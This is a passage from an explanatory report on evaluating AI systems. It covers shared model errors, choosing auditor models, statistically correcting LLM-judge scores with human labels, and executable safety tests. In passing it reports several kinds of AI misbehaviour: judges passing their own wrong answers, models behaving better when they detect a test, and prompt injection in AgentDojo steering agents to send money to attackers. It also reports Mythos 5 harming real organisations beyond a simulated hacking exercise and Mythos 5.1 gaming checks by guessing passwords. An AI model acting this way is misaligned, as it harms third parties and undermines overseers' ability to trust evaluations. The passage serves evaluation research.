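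Real models also fail together more often than their correlations suggest. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those 17 problems.

### Choosing a checker by its errors

Lower correlation does not always mean that fewer errors get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study what happens when two models assess the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

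$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another developer that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this rate to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the rate is 9.5%, which removes most of the improvement.

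Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 openly available models from five families, using probes to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal states. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, apparently because two families were each represented by a single weak model. When those two families were excluded, the share was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. Across individual pairs and datasets, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models belong to the same family poorly predicts how many errors they will share.

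The same paper describes a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The method is to give two models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the test could prove this for only 2% to 11%. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent, and models that share a misconception would usually answer this way.

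Testing a checker on the actual task is more informative. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that experts or most people favoured one option. A second model, the auditor, read the first model's reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows the share of correct final answers for four kinds of cue.

| Arrangement | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Distracting remark | User's own opinion |
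|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, audited by Qwen2.5-72B | 0.835 | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, audited by GPT-4o | 0.887 | 0.828 | 0.940 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, audited by Kimi K2.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.715 |

Auditing within the Qwen family raised accuracy from 0.665 to 0.740 on questions that cited experts, and GPT-4o did better than the Qwen chain on three of the four cues. But the Qwen chain used Qwen2.5-72B to audit a much smaller model, whereas GPT-4o audited Qwen2.5-72B. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well another Qwen model would have audited Qwen2.5-72B. Each figure comes from only 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

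The results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 are a clearer reason not to choose an auditor by its brand or general ability. Answering alone, Kimi resisted false claims about majority opinion better than any other model tested, with an accuracy of 0.875. But when it audited Qwen's answers to the same questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.830 to 0.400. Four of the five outside auditors lowered Qwen's accuracy on those questions.

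Wang and colleagues then built a rule for selecting the auditor from three measures: how differently a candidate behaved from Qwen, how well it resisted each cue alone, and how well it had corrected Qwen's answers on calibration questions. The rule selected GPT-4o for three of the cues and GLM-5, from Zhipu AI, for questions in which the user stated an opinion. On new questions, accuracy was 0.884 with the rule, 0.824 with GPT-4o as the auditor every time, and 0.805 with no audit. When the researchers left out the calibration results, the rule selected Kimi every time and accuracy fell to 0.660.

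Using the rule requires knowing which kind of cue a question contains, and the auditor it selects for one task isn't always the best for another. GLM-5 was the best auditor for factual questions in which the user stated an opinion, but GPT-4o was best when the task was to choose between two replies. A developer would therefore need examples with known answers from each task before trusting an auditor on that task.

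## Correcting automatic scores with human labels and executable tests

A developer can use examples with known answers to choose an auditor, and also to measure how far a judge's scores are from the truth on average and correct them. The correction works even when the judge is the same model that wrote the outputs.

Without correction, a judge can reverse the ranking of models, which is worse than inflating every score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that this can happen when a judge uses its own answers to mark yes-or-no questions for models more accurate than itself. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A model that gets the same 80 right and 5 more scores 95, because it also agrees with the judge on the 15 that both get wrong. A better model that gets the 80 right and 15 more scores only 85.

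### Adding the judge's average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general correction for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Applied to a judge, the method takes the judge's average score over a large set of outputs. It then adds the average gap between human and judge on a smaller random sample that people have labelled:

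$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j-f(X_j)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict, $Y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and $n$ is the number that people have also labelled. Suppose the judge flags 2.0% of 10,000 outputs as unacceptable. On another 400 outputs from the same source, people flag 5.0% and the judge flags 2.5%. Adding this gap of 2.5 percentage points to the judge's original 2.0% gives a corrected rate of 4.5%.

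The margin of error depends on how much the gap varies from one output to the next:

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

In the example, people flagged 20 of the 400 outputs and the judge flagged 10. Suppose 8 of the judge's 10 flags were correct.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 2.0% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 2.9% to 7.1% |
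| Both combined | 4.5% | 2.7% to 6.3% |

Using only the judge's scores gives the narrowest interval but also the most misleading one, because grading more outputs reduces random error but not bias. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared machine translation systems using only scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model. Their 95% intervals contained the true difference between systems about 30% of the time. After correction with human labels, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

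The correction works whatever the cause of the judge's errors, because the labels measure the combined effect of favouritism, a shared misconception and a bias toward predictable text. However, it changes only the estimated total of unacceptable outputs. In the example, the judge flagged 200 of the 10,000 outputs, some of them wrongly, but about 450 are probably unacceptable. The developer knows that the judge missed many bad outputs but not which ones, so a filter that uses this judge will still let them through.

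### How many labels a judge can save

A bad judge can make the combined estimate less precise than the human labels alone. If all 10 of the judge's flags in the labelled sample had been false alarms, the corrected rate would still be 4.5%, but the margin of error would grow from 1.8 to 2.7 points. Human labels alone have a margin of 2.1 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

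$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

$\bar Y$ is the human average, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the judge's averages on the large and small sets. The data determine the weight, which is close to zero if the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels. The estimate is then close to the human average. In the original example, the weight is about 0.74 and the estimate becomes 4.6%.

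With the best weight and plenty of judge verdicts, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between judge and human. In the example, the correlation is 0.55, so the method saves about 30% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that when both kinds of score are yes-or-no, no other unbiased method that uses only these scores can do better.

They also prove that the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed if it agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model succeeds. This limit can easily apply in a safety test. If a model is safe in 99% of its replies, a judge with 98% accuracy is less accurate than one that approves everything, so it cannot save more than half the labels.

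The reduction in human labels is often smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues found that judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when a leading 2024 model graded a much weaker one. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If each answer were equally likely to win and there were no ties, that agreement would correspond to a correlation of 0.37 and reduce the human labels needed by about 13%. *The RAT* (2026), a paper on systems that look up documents before answering, added verdicts from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled samples. The judge accepted so many bad answers that even a large number of its verdicts could not replace a modest number of human labels.

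Comparing a modified model with the original can take fewer labels if people label both models' answers to the same prompts, because differences in prompt difficulty then cancel out. In Gao and colleagues' six translation datasets, using different inputs for each system increased the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167% on average.

### Correcting for misses and false alarms

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses two error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Let $m$ be the share of unacceptable outputs that the judge misses and $a$ the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. If the true rate of unacceptable outputs is $\theta$, the judge flags a share

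$$p=\theta(1-m)+(1-\theta)a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-a}{1-m-a}$$

In the example, the judge missed 12 of the 20 unacceptable outputs (a 60% miss rate) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 380 acceptable ones (a 0.5% false-alarm rate), which gives a corrected rate of 3.7%. The 95% interval is wide, from about 1% to 6.5%, because the miss rate is estimated from only 20 outputs.

This method has an advantage when the labelled set contains an unusual share of failures. Suppose a developer gathers 200 unacceptable and 200 acceptable outputs to study the judge, which flags 80 of the unacceptable outputs and one of the acceptable ones. The error rates are nearly the same as before, and the formula gives 3.8%. Prediction-powered inference would add a gap of almost 30 points and give a far too high rate of about 32%, unless the developer reweighted the labels to match ordinary outputs. Lee and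 colleagues show that their method stays unbiased here as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

But correcting a judge's scores with human labels can give a worse estimate of the rate of bad outputs than using the same labels to estimate it directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction helps. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right at least 85% of the time even in the easiest case, when half of the outputs are bad. The requirement rises to about 96% when 5% are bad and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the judge's task was easier.

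With few labels, the formula can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether models recommended items that exist in a catalogue. For its film catalogue, only three of the labelled items did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this instability by limiting their estimates of the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. They estimated how often Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, gave unsafe replies, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Their basic method had about 9% less squared error than the best alternatives. A version that estimated error rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence had over 30% less when labels were scarce. However, the estimate is slightly biased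 if the range is wrong.

Shen and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate does the most damage. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a 1% false-alarm rate nearly doubles the number of flags, even if the judge catches every unsafe output.

### Error rates that change from model to model

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a developer can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged two smaller models on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

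| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in points | Mistral judge | Gemma 4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Reusing the error rates multiplied the error in the raw scores by about 2.2 for the Mistral judge and 1.6 for the Gemma judge, and the resulting intervals clearly pointed to the wrong model as better. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them, so a shared model family does not explain the problem. The Mistral judge accepted Gemma 3's right answers only 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen.

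Using separate labels restored the correct direction of the difference but overstated its size. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making a weaker claim when those rates are high. Retraining or steering a model can change its style and its mistakes, so a developer should not assume that labels for the original model's outputs will correct the modified model's scores.

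### Giving the judge a correct answer

People can also give the judge a reference answer before it reaches a verdict. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers to 200 questions, mostly about business and finance, and had trained analysts mark them as correct or incorrect. Judges then chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, with no reference, a reference written by the judge itself, or one written or corrected by a person. The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts, measured by kappa.

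| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

When a judge writes its own answer key, the check is circular. The key helped on questions the judge could already answer but gave very poor results on the others. The human reference nearly closed the gap between the two groups of questions. It also reduced the judges' tendency to pass their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

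Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with human references does better than a strong judge with references it generated itself. This held when the judge graded one answer at a time, with Qwen scoring 0.63 using human references and GPT-4o scoring 0.52 using its own. When the judge compared two answers, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

Correctness matters most in a reference answer. When people checked GPT-4o's answers and kept only the correct ones, these worked about as well as human-written references. Checking takes less work than writing, since each new question and answer took about an hour to create. But it is still necessary, because 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers in mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

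Reference answers work well for questions with a definite answer. A request for advice in a crisis has many acceptable replies and many dangerous ones, so a judge can learn much less by comparing a reply with a single reference answer.

### Whose labels, and of which outputs

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree. Krumdick and colleagues' three analysts were unanimous on 54% of the items, even with the reference answers in front of them, and another 13% were dropped as too ambiguous to use. The annotators in the four-family experiment also had trouble agreeing. Two independent doctors reviewed the safety of the same replies to shortened medical messages, and one approved 52% while the other approved 70%. A judge's corrected score would therefore differ by 18 points depending on which doctor it was corrected to match, and more labels from the same two doctors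 would not settle which was right.

A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the usual practice of reducing several ratings to one "gold" label can lead developers to choose judges that perform up to 34% worse than the best one available. Publishing a corrected rate for each annotator would at least show how much the rate depends on the annotator's standards.

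The labels must also be independent of the judge. In the catalogue study, the judge came from the same company as one of the models that made the recommendations. Measured against the human labels, the judge's net error was almost the same on that model's items (−4.1 points) as on the others' (−3.9). Comparing these errors is the right way to test whether the judge favours models from its own company. But the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have swayed the labellers towards it and hidden some of the judge's errors.

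Finally, the labelled outputs must resemble those the developer wants to make a claim about. A random sample of replies to benchmark prompts can correct a judge's score on that benchmark, but not its score on conversations with real users. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even accurate labels from that test will overstate how well it behaves with real users.

### Rare failures

Measuring rare events takes a great many labels, even when the labels are perfect and cover the right outputs. If a share $r$ of outputs is harmful, the chance of finding none in $n$ random outputs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives roughly $3/n$, the highest rate that is still plausible when none of the $n$ outputs is harmful.

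| Labelled outputs, all harmless | 95% upper limit on the harmful share | Harmful outputs still possible per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

These limits assume that people recognise every harmful output. If they catch only 80%, a sample of 300 in which they find none gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the rate of harmful outputs.

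Adding a judge doesn't remove this limit, though a careless calculation can hide it. If neither people nor the judge flag anything in 300 outputs, the difference between their labels is always zero, so its estimated variance is zero too. The standard approximation then gives a margin of error close to zero, although the judge could be missing harm in up to 1% of outputs. Gao and colleagues found in simulations that the usual test based on this approximation can give too many false positives when the labelled sample is small. They propose a test that shuffles the signs of the observed differences, but it can't detect a kind of failure that never appeared in the sample.

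A judge is more useful for deciding which outputs people should review. In the earlier example, people could read all 200 flagged outputs and remove every false alarm. They would still need to check a random sample of the 9,800 that passed. If they sampled 300 and found no harmful outputs, up to about 100 could still remain among the 9,800. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate how many human ratings a given precision requires, and concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for safety and mental health.

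### Checking what happened

For some tasks, a program can check the output without relying on a person's or model's judgment, by running code to test whether it works or inspecting a test environment after an agent has finished. GPT-5 approved 38% of its own failed attempts at programming tests, but the result of running the same programs doesn't depend on who wrote them.

AgentDojo, a safety benchmark released by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, applies this idea to agents that handle email, bank accounts and travel bookings in a simulated environment. An attacker hides an instruction in the data the agent reads, such as to send money to the attacker's account. When the agent has finished, a short program checks the environment to see whether the agent carried out that instruction. Another program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, which exposes agents that stay safe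 by doing nothing. A language model judging the same record would also read the hidden instruction and might obey it.

Such checks use few enough resources to run on every trial, which eases the problem of rare failures. Their results can also replace human labels in the corrections above, as long as the program measures the harm in question.

An executable test often measures only part of the harm it is meant to detect. A program that checks only for payments to the attacker will pass an agent that emails the user's bank statement to a stranger. The final state may also show no harm when a harmful attempt failed by luck, such as a payment to a mistyped account number. Checking the full log of actions catches more than checking the final state, but someone still has to specify which actions count as harmful.

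Harm can also occur outside the environment. When Mythos 5 went beyond a simulated hacking exercise and affected real organisations, a program that inspected only the simulated network would not have detected the damage. An agent may also pass the program's checks without doing the task properly, as Mythos 5.1 could by guessing passwords in some of its training exercises.

The largest gap in executable tests is harm done with words. Dangerous medical advice, flattery that feeds a delusion, or a lie about a completed task may leave every file and bank balance as it should be. A program can check the outbox to verify an agent's claim that it sent an email, but it cannot test whether advice to a distressed teenager was good. Developers still need people to label a sample of such outputs.
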